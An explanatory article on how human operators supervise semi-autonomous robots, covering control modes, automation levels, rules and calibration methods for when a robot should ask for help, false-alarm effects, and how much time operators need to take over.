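# Human operators of semi-autonomous robots and the real-time decisions they are asked to make

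## How a person directs a robot that partly runs itself

A semi-autonomous robot does part of its task on its own and relies on a person, the operator, for the rest. The operator may work from a van across the street or from another continent, and knows the scene mainly through the robot's cameras and other sensors.

A tracked robot about the size of a suitcase, for example, is searching an office building. It plans its own route and maps each room with a laser scanner before moving on. On the second floor it comes to a closed door. The software can recognise a door, and the robot's arm could probably push this one open, but the software has no rule for deciding whether it should, since there may be a frightened employee, a gunman or nothing on the other side. The robot stops, sends a help request (a call for the operator's decision or action) and waits. A tone sounds in the van, where the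 operator has spent the last ten minutes on other work. The operator now has to look at a picture of the door and decide whether the robot should open it.

Twenty years ago, robots could already drive long distances between human interventions. The National Research Council's *Interfaces for Ground and Air Military Robots* (2005) describes US Army trials in which experimental vehicles drove some 600 kilometres. They covered 93 percent of the distance unaided at one site and 96 percent at an urban one. They operated unaided for a smaller share of the time, about 88 percent, and each human intervention took one to three minutes. The share of time may have been lower because the vehicles stopped or moved slowly while a person resolved the problem.

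### Who steers, who decides and who can refuse

The oldest arrangement is teleoperation, in which a person continuously controls the robot's movements from a distance. The operator would steer our robot down the corridor with a joystick, stop it at the door and guide its arm onto the handle. The person makes all the decisions, with one common exception. Murphy (2019), in *Telesystems*, a set of slides accompanying a robotics textbook, describes guarded motion, in which the robot protects itself against unintended results of a command. For example, it stops at the top of a staircase however hard the operator pushes the stick. Murphy calls teleoperation the state of the practice for most mobile robots in American defence and public safety. The work is tiring, and operators see the world as if through a keyhole and have to work out from that narrow view where the robot's body is in relation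 to the walls.

Under shared control the person and the software both contribute at the same moment. The operator brings the gripper roughly to the door handle, while the software lines it up and limits the force. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-in-the-Loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics*, write the mixture as a weighted sum:

u = α·u_h + β·u_r, with α + β = 1

The software blends the operator's command, u_h, with its own, u_r, to produce u, which goes through a safety check before it reaches the motors. The weight α sets how much the operator's command counts. At 1 the robot is fully teleoperated, and at 0 it runs itself. In the two-armed construction robot, the weights change only when the work moves to a new stage, such as approaching the wall.

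The same system follows an explicit order of priority. An emergency stop overrides everything else. Next come limits on force, speed and working area, then the operator, who can take over by squeezing a grip button, and finally the software's own plan. An operator who has taken over therefore still cannot push the drill past the force limit. When Chen and colleagues tested the robot, full automation performed best while conditions matched the calibration, but shared control coped better once disturbances exceeded what the automatic routine could correct. The tests used a laboratory mock-up and ten novice operators, so the result is only suggestive for a robot in a hazardous building.

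A person and a robot can also take turns, which Murphy calls traded control. In the 1990s, a Carnegie Mellon University vehicle travelled from Pittsburgh to San Diego and drove itself nearly all the way. People took over for parts such as getting on and off the interstate.

In supervisory control the operator sets goals, watches progress and steps in when needed. "Search the second floor and leave closed doors alone" is a supervisory command. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, define it as intermittent interaction with a computer that is itself connected to the task: the person sends commands and receives feedback, and the computer does the continuous work. So the robot steers and makes the small decisions. The operator makes the large ones and can stop the robot at any time, although the software may reject a goal that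 it has no means of reaching. (Murphy uses the term more widely, for everything from manual control of an unseen robot up to full autonomy, and readers will meet both usages.)

Remote assistance gives the operator the least control. The operator supplies advice or information, but the robot controls its own movement throughout. For instance, the operator might confirm that a door leads to the stairwell and tell our robot it may go through. If the laser scanner then detects a person standing where the door would swing, the software can override that advice. Driverless taxis, or robotaxis, are the best-known users of remote assistance.

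One robot may go through several of these modes in an hour. For example, it might search under supervisory control and send the operator a request when it reaches a door. The operator might then take manual control of the arm because the door handle is stiff.

### Approval, veto and the levels of automation

A second distinction is what happens if the operator does nothing. When the operator is in the loop, the robot acts only after a person approves, so it shows the operator the door and waits for approval to open it. When the operator is on the loop, the robot acts unless a person stops it. It announces that it will open the door in fifteen seconds and does so if no one objects, even if the operator was looking the other way.

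The Patriot air-defence missile system has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must approve each launch, and an automatic mode, in which the operator has a limited time to veto the computer's decision. Cummings and colleagues put that time at roughly 15 seconds, which they consider too short to sort out false targets and tell friend from foe.

Approval and veto are adjacent levels on a longer scale of automation. The scale most people still cite has ten levels and comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of the remote control of underwater vehicles and their manipulators. The table shows the simplified form that later became usual, with the closed door as the example.

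| Level | What the computer does | At the door |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The operator works out alone what could be done |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Open, knock, go round, wait |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Open or go round |
| 4 | Suggests one | Open |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Opens after a yes |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Opens after fifteen seconds unless stopped |
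| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | Opens and reports it |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | Opens and logs it |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if its program so determines | Opens, and may or may not report it |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone | Opens; the operator has no part in it |

At level 5 the person is in the loop, in the sense that they approve each action before the machine carries it out, and at level 6 they are on the loop.

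However, a single number is a poor description of a whole robot's level of automation. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided a task into four stages, each of which can have its own level: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. Our robot gathers information almost entirely by itself, since it points its own scanner and draws its own map. It also does a good deal of the analysis when it labels one shape a door and another a cupboard. The choice of what to do is close to manual, because a person decides whether the door opens. Acting is highly automated if the arm turns the handle without help. If the handle jams, the operator takes over the arm, and acting becomes manual while the map keeps updating automatically.

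The claim that "a human makes the decision" may be true of the third stage even though software has determined, in the first two, nearly everything the human sees. If the analysis has labelled the room behind the door as empty, the operator bases the choice on that label, and people tend to accept such labels with too little checking.

Some experimental evidence supports looking at stages separately. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports a laboratory control task in which people had less to do and understood the situation better when the computer selected among the options, though overall performance rose only slightly. When person and computer drew up the options jointly, performance was significantly worse than when either did it alone. Researchers dispute whether such findings carry over to real control rooms. Jamieson and Skraaning, who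 study how people work with automation, agree with fellow researcher Kaber that existing models may fail to describe what operators do in complex systems. The levels and stages are safer to use for describing who does what than for predicting how well it will go.

### Awareness, workload, latency and fallback

To answer well at the door, the operator first needs situation awareness. The usual definition, which Cummings and colleagues take from the engineer Mica Endsley, has three parts: perceiving the important cues, understanding what they mean together, and anticipating what comes next. An operator may see a strip of light under the door, conclude that someone is probably inside, and expect that person to come out when the handle moves. Noticing the light doesn't help an operator who draws no conclusion from it.

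Workload is the demand that a task places on the operator's capacity. Researchers often measure it with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire in which people rate a task they have just done on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. The full version weights the scales by how much each mattered to the person, while the "raw" version averages them. Chen and colleagues used the raw version when they found a substantially lower workload for drilling under shared control than under full teleoperation. Because people rate the task as a whole afterwards, ten very demanding seconds in a quiet hour may barely change the score. Bray-Miners, Ste-Croix and Morton (2012) reviewed 53 publications for the Canadian defence department in *Human–Robot Interaction Literature Review* and found that researchers most often measured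 situation awareness, workload and performance.

Latency is the delay between an event at the robot and its display to the operator, or between a command and its effect. The two delays add up. Suppose the picture takes one second to arrive, the operator takes one second to react and the command takes one second to return. A robot moving at half a metre per second will travel a metre and a half before the command takes effect. Real delays can be much longer. Murphy describes the crash of DarkStar, an unmanned aircraft whose satellite link alone added seven seconds. Engineers had also built the pilots' display for diagnosing faults, not for flying. According to Murphy, even experts could not have taken control in time. She concludes that direct human control is a poor emergency plan unless the designers have worked out beforehand how control will pass to the operator.

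If the operator doesn't answer, the robot uses its safe fallback, such as stopping or holding fire. For the robot at the door, standing still will usually do, unless the building is on fire or the robot is blocking the only way out. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) addressed the general problem for factories and power plants. She argued that the system should shut down automatically where doing so is simple and cheap. An aircraft in flight cannot shut down, so something or someone has to keep it stable. A human can respond if the process can be left for several minutes while the operator finds out what is wrong. If a failure unfolds within seconds, only a reliable automatic response will work, and if no one can build one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the plant should not be built.

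### Why automation leaves the hard part

That advice is part of a larger argument, and the argument is why people still read the five-page paper on process control by Bainbridge, a London psychologist. It starts with designers who regard the human operator as unreliable and try to remove the operator from the system. They automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of remaining tasks, for which they may have provided little support.

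The tasks left to the operator tend to be hard, and automation also takes away the skill and knowledge needed to do them. Manual skill fades without use. An experienced plant operator brings a process to a new setting in a few smooth moves, while an unpractised one repeatedly overshoots and corrects. Operators also lose track of the plant's current state. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled a plant by hand might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone who must suddenly step in has had no such preparation and acts on minimal information. Even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens, so the operator cannot solve this by watching more closely. Yet a takeover usually comes when something has gone wrong, which is when the operator needs more skill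 than average and a lighter workload. *The ironies of human factors (2025)* restates the point that the human contribution becomes more crucial as the control system becomes more advanced.

The same argument applies to the search robot. Driving it by hand down every corridor is dull work, but the operator arrives at a closed door knowing which offices had lights on and where a chair lay overturned. If the robot settles 95 of every 100 rooms by itself (an assumed figure), the operator decides only about the five it can't settle, without having seen the corridors leading to them. The operator's decisions are therefore harder on average, with less preparation for each.

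Bainbridge wrote about process plants, with examples from flight decks, and argued from other people's studies rather than from an experiment on robots. Robots are easier to direct in one respect, because a decision about a closed door can often wait, unlike one about an overheating reactor. They are harder in another, because a robot may send its request from a street its operator has never seen, while a plant operator watches the same plant every day. Bainbridge also acknowledged that frequent alarms keep an operator in practice, so the difficulty grows as the robot improves and its requests become rare.

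### Soldiers, police and robotaxis

Much of this applies across settings. Chen, Haas and colleagues (2006) surveyed robots in war, police work, rescue and space exploration in *Human-Robot Interface*, written for the US Army. They held that several problems of working with robots recur whatever the application. Still, the closed door poses a different problem in each of three settings.

According to the National Research Council's workshop summary, human operators should stay in control in military operations because an intelligent enemy makes prediction so difficult. The enemy may have closed a door because the robot was coming, may have put a decoy behind it, or may jam the radio link just as the operator tries to respond to the robot.

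Police officers can also face an adversary, such as a barricaded gunman, but under a different body of law. Broadly, the law of armed conflict lets soldiers attack enemy fighters whether or not those fighters threaten anyone at that moment, while police in most democracies may use deadly force only against a serious and usually immediate danger. A police operator may therefore be barred from using deadly force against someone a military operator could lawfully attack, and has to judge through a camera what that person is about to do.

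A robotaxi's operator has no weapons to fire and rarely faces an enemy, but the car can't always safely stop and wait for the operator's answer. The search robot can wait at its door for an hour with little harm, whereas a stopped car may be in a lane of moving traffic, on a railway crossing or in front of a fire engine.

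## Deciding when the robot should ask the operator

The search robot stopped at the closed door because its software had no rule for opening it. Most decisions about asking are less clear-cut. The robot usually has a plausible next action that might be wrong, and its designers must decide how likely an error has to be before the robot interrupts a person. They must also decide whether to rely on requests at all, since an operator who is watching can step in without one.

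### Who starts the exchange

An operator who watches the robot and decides when to step in isn't interrupted but can do little other work. The operator misses failures when their attention drifts, and misses them more often when watching several robots. If the robot asks for help instead, the operator is free between requests. However, each request interrupts the operator, whether or not the robot needed help, and the robot won't ask about a failure it doesn't detect. If either the operator or the robot can initiate help, each can catch some of the failures the other misses. But the operator then has to watch the robot and also handle its requests, and may watch less carefully because they expect the robot to ask.

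Large fleets more or less have to rely on the robots to ask for help. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), a post on the robotaxi company's blog, remote assistants answer specific requests from a car, which can use or reject the advice, and do not continuously monitor any vehicle. In February 2026 about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Even with many of the cars parked, that was too few people to watch the rest.

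In *ThriftyDAgger*, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) had ten people supervise three simulated robot arms, each of which had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. When participants watched all three arms and chose when to take over, the arms completed an average of 5.1 tasks per session. In the other conditions, the robots asked for help, and participants played a memory card game between requests. With the researchers' own method, the arms completed 9.2 tasks, and participants stepped in less often (7.9 times against 10.6) while also making good progress in the card game. With an older method that asked 22 times per session, the arms completed only 3.0 tasks, so too many requests can be worse than none.

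When both the operator and the software can change who controls the robot, they can come into conflict. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2021), in *Mixed-initiative Variable Autonomy for Remotely Operated Mobile Robots*, let both switch a robot between teleoperation and autonomous navigation. In simulation, this improved navigation and performance on a second task, and reduced workload, compared with letting only the operator switch. On a physical robot, the operator and the software sometimes competed for control. Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017), in *Humans and Autonomy*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, argue that such systems need protocols stating whose decision takes precedence and when. The conflict should be milder where the software can only ask, because a request leaves the operator in control.

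### When people step in unprompted

Relying on operators to watch the robot also assumes that they can recognise when to step in. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, tested this with 27 staff and doctoral students from an Australian research agency and a university: 11 novices, 11 with intermediate experience and 5 with substantial experience. Each watched recorded runs of a simulated tracked robot exploring four tunnels, so everyone saw the same events until they stepped in. At a planned point in each tunnel, the robot got into difficulty, for example by jamming itself in a narrow passage or ignoring an unexplored branch. Participants could step in once per tunnel by placing a point on the map for the robot to drive to. The researchers measured timing against a reference moment ten seconds after the robot became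 stuck.

Novices stepped in significantly earlier than intermediate and experienced operators, and their timing varied less. They reacted to obvious signs, such as a robot standing still by a wall, while more experienced people gave it time to free itself. The researchers then ran the simulation forward to see what each intervention achieved. The area the robot covered after help from novices did not differ significantly from the area it covered alone. It covered more after help from intermediate and experienced operators. In one of the four tunnels, though, the robot did better alone than with help, because it met no serious trouble until near the end.

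The timing result is weaker than its p-value of 0.006 suggests. Each participant completed four runs, and the reported degrees of freedom imply that the analysis treated all 108 runs as independent, so one cautious person counts four times. The experienced group also had only five members. Still, the direction of the effect is plausible, and the questionnaire answers make it more of a problem. Novices rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10, about the same as the experienced operators and well above the intermediates' 4.2, although only 19 people answered. Most participants, especially novices, preferred the robot to ask for help, even though novices' help was the least useful to it.

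### A rule for asking

Whether the robot should ask depends on the operator's chance of error as well as its own. Let p_r be the probability that the robot chooses wrongly if it acts alone, and p_o the probability that the operator chooses wrongly when asked. Let C be the loss from a wrong choice, and A the loss from interrupting the operator and delaying the robot.

Acting alone has an expected cost of p_r × C. Asking has an expected cost of p_o × C + A. Asking is the cheaper of the two when

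(p_r − p_o) × C > A

Suppose the robot at the door has a 0.05 chance of error and the operator has a 0.01 chance. Suppose also that an error counts as a loss of 1,000 and a request as a loss of 20, in whatever unit the organisation uses. Asking reduces the expected loss from error by 0.04 × 1,000 = 40, which exceeds 20, so the robot should ask. If time pressure raises the operator's chance of error to 0.04, the reduction falls to 10 and the robot should not ask, although its own chance of error is unchanged. The break-even point is an operator error chance of 0.03.

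Higher stakes favour asking. If an error meant a loss of 10,000, even the hurried operator would still be worth consulting, since the gain would be 100. But if the operator is no better than the robot, asking is not justified however high the stakes. It is therefore important to measure p_o on the doors that the robot asks about. These are harder, and an operator who misjudges one ordinary door in a hundred may misjudge many more of them.

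The rule so far leaves out the safe fallback, which for our robot is to leave the door shut, mark it on the map and search elsewhere. Suppose this option carries a penalty of 40, because someone will have to come back to the door.

| Choice | Operator has time | Operator is under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Act alone | 50 | 50 |
| Ask | 10 + 20 = 30 | 40 + 20 = 60 |
| Safe fallback | 40 | 40 |

Asking is the best option when the operator has time, and leaving the door shut is best when the operator does not. A designer who compared only the first two rows would have the robot open the door when the operator has no time, which is when opening it is most dangerous. The order changes again if the fallback is itself dangerous, as it is for a robotaxi stopped in moving traffic.

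The choice of fallback is especially important for weapons. Barnes and colleagues quote a 2012 US Defense Department directive that barred semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms from selecting and engaging new targets on their own when communications failed. By contrast, the Patriot system in its automatic mode fires if the operator does not respond, on the assumption that an incoming missile will do more harm than a mistaken launch.

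### Estimating the robot's chance of error

To apply the rule, the robot needs a value of p_r for the scene in front of it. The simplest methods wait until the robot is visibly in trouble. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the tunnel experiment, used one such method as a baseline. The robot sends an alert if it has moved less than four centimetres in more than 12 seconds, or if it has explored nothing new for ten seconds. This is adequate for a robot stuck in a tunnel but useless at a door where the first sign of error may be a gunshot.

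ThriftyDAgger, the method behind the ring experiment, tries to detect trouble earlier by estimating novelty and risk. To estimate novelty, the designers train several versions of the control software on different samples of the same human demonstrations and compare what each version would do next. Wide disagreement suggests a scene unlike those in the demonstrations. Risk is one minus a separate model's estimate of the probability that the robot will reach its goal from its current state. The robot asks for help when either value is too high. It needs both estimates because some scenes, such as the last few centimetres of threading the ring, are familiar but leave little room for error. The robot also learned from the help it received. After training, it succeeded without help in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 49 when Hoque and colleagues removed either estimate.

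Robots that plan with a language model can also use the probability that the model assigns to each possible answer to decide when to ask. But the model can assign a high probability to a wrong answer, and answers with a probability of 0.9 are not necessarily right nine times in ten.

### Conformal prediction step by step

Conformal prediction uses such unreliable scores to set a threshold with a known error rate. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, applied it to robot planning in a system called KnowNo, and much later work builds on theirs. A language model proposes four possible next actions, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a confidence between 0 and 1. The method works as follows with 99 calibration tasks and an allowed error rate of 10 percent.

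1. People label the right option in each of the 99 tasks.
2. For each task, the software calculates one minus the model's confidence in the right option. A high score means that the model gave the right answer little support.
3. The software sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one at position (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. (If the result is not a whole number, it rounds up.) Say that this score is 0.85.
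4. In a new scene, the software keeps every option with a confidence of at least 1 − 0.85 = 0.15.
5. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. If more than one remains, it asks the operator to choose among them.

At our door the model might give "open" 0.62, "knock" 0.22, "go round" 0.10, "wait" 0.04 and the unlisted option 0.02. Two options pass the threshold, so the robot asks the operator. At a second door the model might give "open" 0.91. Only that option passes, so the robot opens the door without asking.

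The 90th score works because, if the new task comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90 percent chance of being no higher than the 90th old score, in which case the right option is among those that remain. This holds even if the model's confidence is inaccurate. A poor model assigns lower confidence to the right answers, which loosens the threshold, so more options remain and the robot asks more often. When Ren and colleagues replaced their usual model with one biased towards certain answer letters, the planner still met its target in the kitchen tasks, but it needed help in 86 percent of them instead of 67 percent.

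Reaching a target success rate can require many requests for help. In a test with a real robot arm sorting toy food, the target was 75 percent. The arm achieved 74 percent, compared with 38 percent without help, but it asked at 58 percent of the steps and at least once in 92 percent of the trials. The tasks were deliberately ambiguous, so a robot in regular use might ask less often, but nobody could supervise a large fleet if each robot asked as often as this arm did.

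The guarantee also applies only to the average over all tasks. In a hypothetical case where one door in twenty is barricaded, a robot that handles 93 percent of ordinary doors and 33 percent of barricaded ones correctly still meets a 90 percent target. The guarantee assumes that the operator answers correctly. It covers only the choice of action, so the robot may still fail to carry that action out. In the kitchen tests, the planner chose correctly 87 percent of the time, while the robot completed 76 percent of the tasks.

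The 90 percent figure is even less reliable in unfamiliar scenes, because it assumes that the new score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. That assumption fails if the 99 calibration tasks came from tidy offices in daylight and the robot is now in a smoke-filled school. The model may give "open" 0.95 even though the scene is unlike anything in its calibration set. Only that option then passes the threshold, so the robot opens the door without asking. In military or police work, an adversary can create such scenes on purpose.

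Recent successors to *Robots That Ask For Help* address parts of the problem. That paper already scored a sequence of decisions by its least confident step. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) goes further for software that turns camera images and instructions directly into movements. It sets the threshold by running whole tasks and recording whether each succeeds, since one doubtful movement can ruin the rest of the task. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) addresses excessive asking. Its software lists what the person might have meant, with a probability for each meaning, before judging the possible actions. This led to fewer requests and smaller sets of options, which still usually included the right one.

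*INSIGHT* (2025) instead uses a trained predictor that follows how the uncertainty in the software's output changes over time. The predictor was most reliable when people had labelled the training examples in detail. The study found conformal prediction useful mainly as a baseline for diagnosis. Detailed labels are expensive, and there may be few examples of rare emergencies to label. Calibrating on whole tasks is similarly limited because the practice tasks still have to resemble the real ones.

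### Rationing the operator's help

Even a robot with good estimates may request more help than its operators can give. ThriftyDAgger therefore has the operator set a target for the share of the robot's time steps that may trigger a request. If the target is 1 percent, the software sets its thresholds so that only the top 1 percent of the novelty and risk values seen so far exceed them. In the ring task, the two triggers fired at 1.15 and 0.79 percent of steps, close to the target.

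Hoque and colleagues calculate the burden on the operator as

burden = number of interventions × (switching time + length of each intervention)

If an operator intervenes ten times, and each intervention takes 5 steps to switch control and 20 steps of steering, the total burden is 250 steps. When switching is slow, many brief interventions burden the operator more than a few long ones. So the software returns control only once the robot's risk has fallen well below the level that triggered the request, which prevents control from passing back and forth.

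A budget protects the operator's time, but it isn't directly tied to how serious an error would be. If the software keeps recalculating its thresholds during a long search of a dangerous building, it may start to treat that level of risk as normal and stop asking about it. For a robot that might hurt someone, I would fix the threshold according to the potential harm and adjust staffing to handle the resulting questions.

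*Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) extends rationing to many robots and several supervisors. The software gives every robot a priority score at each step and sends any free supervisor to the robot with the highest score. In the preferred version, robots that have failed come first, then those whose software is uncertain, then those at risk of failing. With 100 simulated robots and ten supervisors, this version achieved up to 8.8 times as much successful work per unit of human effort as the alternatives, partly by leaving failed robots idle at the start, when teaching the others was a better use of time. Leaving failed robots idle may be acceptable in a warehouse, but not for a police team whose robot is blocking a stairwell.

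The supervisors in the simulation were also software. They understood each robot's situation perfectly and could move between robots without delay, which spares them the main difficulties of a human operator. In a physical test with four robot arms and two people the advantage was small. Hoque and colleagues suggest one reason: people pick arbitrarily among equally good moves, so the robot's software becomes uncertain about a choice that doesn't matter. Uncertainty alone is then a poor reason to ask. (Requests that arrive together also form a queue, which limits how many robots one operator can handle.)

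The 2026 follow-up to the tunnel experiment comes closest to the rule for asking, because its software predicts how much progress the robot will make alone and how much it will make with help, using records of 134 simulated missions. Training rewarded the software for alerts that led to useful help and penalized it for alerts when the help achieved nothing, or when no help came and the robot recovered anyway. The trained software alerts the operator mostly when the robot is unlikely to progress alone, and more often in those cases when help is likely to work.

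Twenty people then supervised a real four-legged robot outdoors in three ten-minute sessions, while also checking the labels it gave to objects. With the learned alerts, the robot explored 678 square metres on average, against 596 with the simple movement thresholds and 569 with no alerts. The learned system sent 10.7 alerts per session, compared with 17 for the thresholds, and participants reported the lowest workload with it. Most participants were novices, and all sessions used one kind of task in one place, but the study is better evidence than a simulation with perfect supervisors. Jiang and colleagues leave the case of several robots competing for one operator to future work.

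Software that learns to ask only when help is likely to work may stay silent when the robot is stuck and its operator has been unhelpful. In an exploration task, this only means that the robot explores less area. In a police or military search, the software should still alert someone that the robot has stopped, even if no one can fix the problem remotely.

### How false alarms teach operators to ignore requests

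Needless requests take the operator's time and make other requests less believable, and they are hard to avoid when problems are rare. Suppose that a robot meets 1,000 doors and truly needs help at 20 (assumed figures again). Its detector catches 18 of these and wrongly flags a tenth of the other 980. The operator receives 116 requests, and fewer than one in six is necessary. If better software reduces the doors that need help to five while the detector stays the same, fewer than one request in twenty is necessary. So the requests become less believable as the robot improves, unless the detector improves too.

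Researchers distinguish two ways of depending on an alarm. Compliance means responding when the alarm sounds, and reliance means assuming that nothing is wrong while it is silent. False alarms reduce compliance, so people respond more slowly or, in extreme cases, ignore the alarm altogether. Missed failures reduce reliance, so people keep checking the robot and neglect their other work. For a given detector, a more sensitive threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, so the designer has to choose whether to accept less compliance or less reliance.

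Experiments with simulated drone flights support the distinction. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues gave four groups of participants either no warning aid, a perfect one, a 60 percent reliable one that tended towards false alerts, or an equally reliable one that tended towards misses. The participants' gaze patterns were consistent with the two kinds of dependence. In other simulated flights, false alarms were associated with poorer handling of system failures, while misses were associated with poorer performance on the pilots' other tasks. A false alarm is more noticeable than a failure to sound, and Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* that it is unclear whether this difference or a loss of trust explains the results.

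In the experiment with the four-legged robot, 47 percent of the simple threshold alerts led to an intervention and measurable progress, compared with 63 percent of the learned ones. Yet participants trusted the robot about equally with either system and rated the alerts about equally useful. Jiang and colleagues suggest that people could see why the simple alerts had sounded, because the robot had visibly stopped. Ten minutes may also be too short a time to lose trust in an alarm, and an operator on a months-long deployment has far more opportunity to do so.

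The asking cost of 20 in the rule is therefore too low if it leaves out the effect on later requests. If a run of needless requests raises the operator's chance of error from 0.01 to 0.04, the next request isn't worth making, even when the robot has good reason to be unsure. Quick access to the evidence behind an alarm weakens the cry-wolf effect, whereas people who can't check tend to answer every alarm or none. An operator in the van will therefore probably trust requests for longer if they come with the camera image than if they are only a tone.

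## Working out whether the operator has time to decide

Even a well-chosen request fails if the answer arrives too late. The time budget is the time between a help request and the last moment an answer is still useful. For a moving robot, that moment is when it must begin its safe fallback, such as braking, to complete it in time to avoid a collision.

Several things have to happen within the budget. The request and the picture travel to the operator, who has to notice them, work out what is going on, judge what to do and enter an answer. The command then travels back. Take a patrol robot moving at 2 metres per second, about the speed of a slow jog, with these assumed times:

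| Part of the decision | Time | Distance the robot covers |
|---|---|---|
| Video delay | 0.25 s | 0.5 m |
| Noticing the request | 1 s | 2 m |
| Rebuilding situation awareness | 5 s | 10 m |
| Judging and acting | 2 s | 4 m |
| Command delay | 0.25 s | 0.5 m |
| Total | 8.5 s | 17 m |

The robot must therefore ask 17 metres before the point where it would have to brake. The full distance is

distance needed = v × T + v² / (2a)

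where v is the robot's speed, T the total decision time and a the rate at which it slows down. If the robot loses 1 metre per second of speed every second, braking takes 2² / (2 × 1) = 2 metres, so it has to ask 19 metres from the obstacle.

Suppose its sensors recognise the obstacle only at 12 metres. The operator then has (12 − 2) / 2 = 5 seconds, which is too short. The robot can stop before asking, or it can slow to 1 metre per second, which gives the operator about 11 seconds. Faster machines need far more warning. A car at 50 km/h covers 118 metres in 8.5 seconds and needs further distance to brake.

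The sum slightly overestimates the time needed by an operator who starts judging while still looking around. Usually, though, the total is too low by a larger amount, because designers tend to use average times. If one operator needs 12 seconds to understand the scene instead of 5, the total rises to 15.5 seconds and the robot travels 31 metres. It is better to time complete decisions, from the request to the robot's response, and set a time limit that nearly all of them meet.

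### How long people take to return to control

Bainbridge described plant operators who lost track of a process while it ran automatically. *Human Factors of Transitions in Automated Driving* (Lu, 2020) cites a 1995 experiment on this problem by Endsley and Kiris, who automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that recommends decisions, and then made the system fail. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that people had stopped working on the problem and were passively taking in the system's output. If so, leaving operators some active part in the task may help.

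Most measurements of the delay come from people sitting in automated cars. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on drivers who must resume control when the software reaches its limits. It counts takeover time from the request to the first deliberate input, usually a turn of the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or a press of more than 10 percent on the brake pedal. It draws on an earlier analysis of 520 cases that found an average of 2.72 seconds, though the means of the individual studies ran from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Within studies, most drivers typically respond fairly quickly and a few take much longer. In an experiment by Eriksson and Stanton, reported in Claims Journal (2017), 26 people driving a simulator at 70 miles per hour needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over when nothing urgent was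 happening. An operator who answers requests every day will sometimes be at the slow end of such a range.

Takeover times vary partly because of the scene. In one experiment in the review, denser traffic raised younger drivers' average takeover time from 2.58 to 3.52 seconds. The time budget also matters, because people take longer when they have longer. In another experiment, drivers averaged 2.07 seconds when they had 3 seconds and 3.47 when they had 11. A takeover time measured in an emergency therefore shows how fast people can react under pressure, when they also tend to handle the car worse. Without any pressure, takeover times are even less informative. In *Your Interface, Your Control*, Gomaa, Engel and colleagues (2025) gave 37 people in a simulator 4, 8 or 12 seconds' notice with no hazard ahead, and some of them let the countdown run out.

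Researchers have commonly tested a time budget of 7 seconds, although drivers given 7 seconds showed low situation awareness. Recommendations in the review range from 5 to 15 seconds. However, in eight of the eleven studies that Liang and colleagues list, the researchers recommended the longest budget they had tested or a longer one. These studies are better evidence that short budgets fail than that any particular budget is long enough.

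Liang and colleagues propose predicting the takeover time for the particular driver and scene, then adding a buffer. From published recommendations, they calculate an average buffer of 6 seconds on top of a takeover time of 2.65 seconds. Drivers need much of that buffer to steer round the obstacle and steady the car. A robot whose remote operator only answers yes or no could use a shorter buffer, but it still needs some margin for slow answers. The prediction could also take account of what the operator is doing, so that the robot sends its request earlier when the operator is looking at another screen. If a request comes very early, though, people who see nothing wrong may take it for a false alarm.

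### Responding before understanding

An operator who presses a button within a second has noticed the request but may not have understood the scene. Lu describes research by Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf in which drivers could grab the steering wheel quickly while their situation awareness was still impaired. According to two studies in Liang and colleagues' review, the time drivers need to get their hands ready changes little between takeover scenarios, probably because the movement is close to a reflex. Drivers need more time to understand a scene when it is more complicated.

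A fast response can still be a good sign. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) found that drivers with better situation awareness looked up and pressed the mode switch sooner. But their awareness did little to help explain when they began to control the car deliberately, so timing only the button press measures the wrong part of the decision.

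To test understanding directly, Lu had 34 people watch traffic clips of 1 to 20 seconds on a monitor, then rebuild each scene by placing cars on a diagram. Their estimates of the number of cars improved with viewing time and levelled off somewhere between 7 and 12 seconds. In a second experiment, 32 people also had to choose whether to brake, swerve left, swerve right or leave the automation in control. In some clips, a car ahead in their lane slowed to a stop. With 9 seconds of viewing, participants chose correctly in only 75 percent of these hazardous scenes. With 1 second, the hazard made them less aware of the rest of the road because they stopped checking the rear-view mirror.

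The 5 seconds assumed for the patrol robot would therefore be optimistic on a busy road, though perhaps fair in an empty corridor with one closed door. Using Lu's 75 percent in the rule for asking would raise the operator's chance of error from the 0.04 assumed for a hurried operator in the door example to 0.25.

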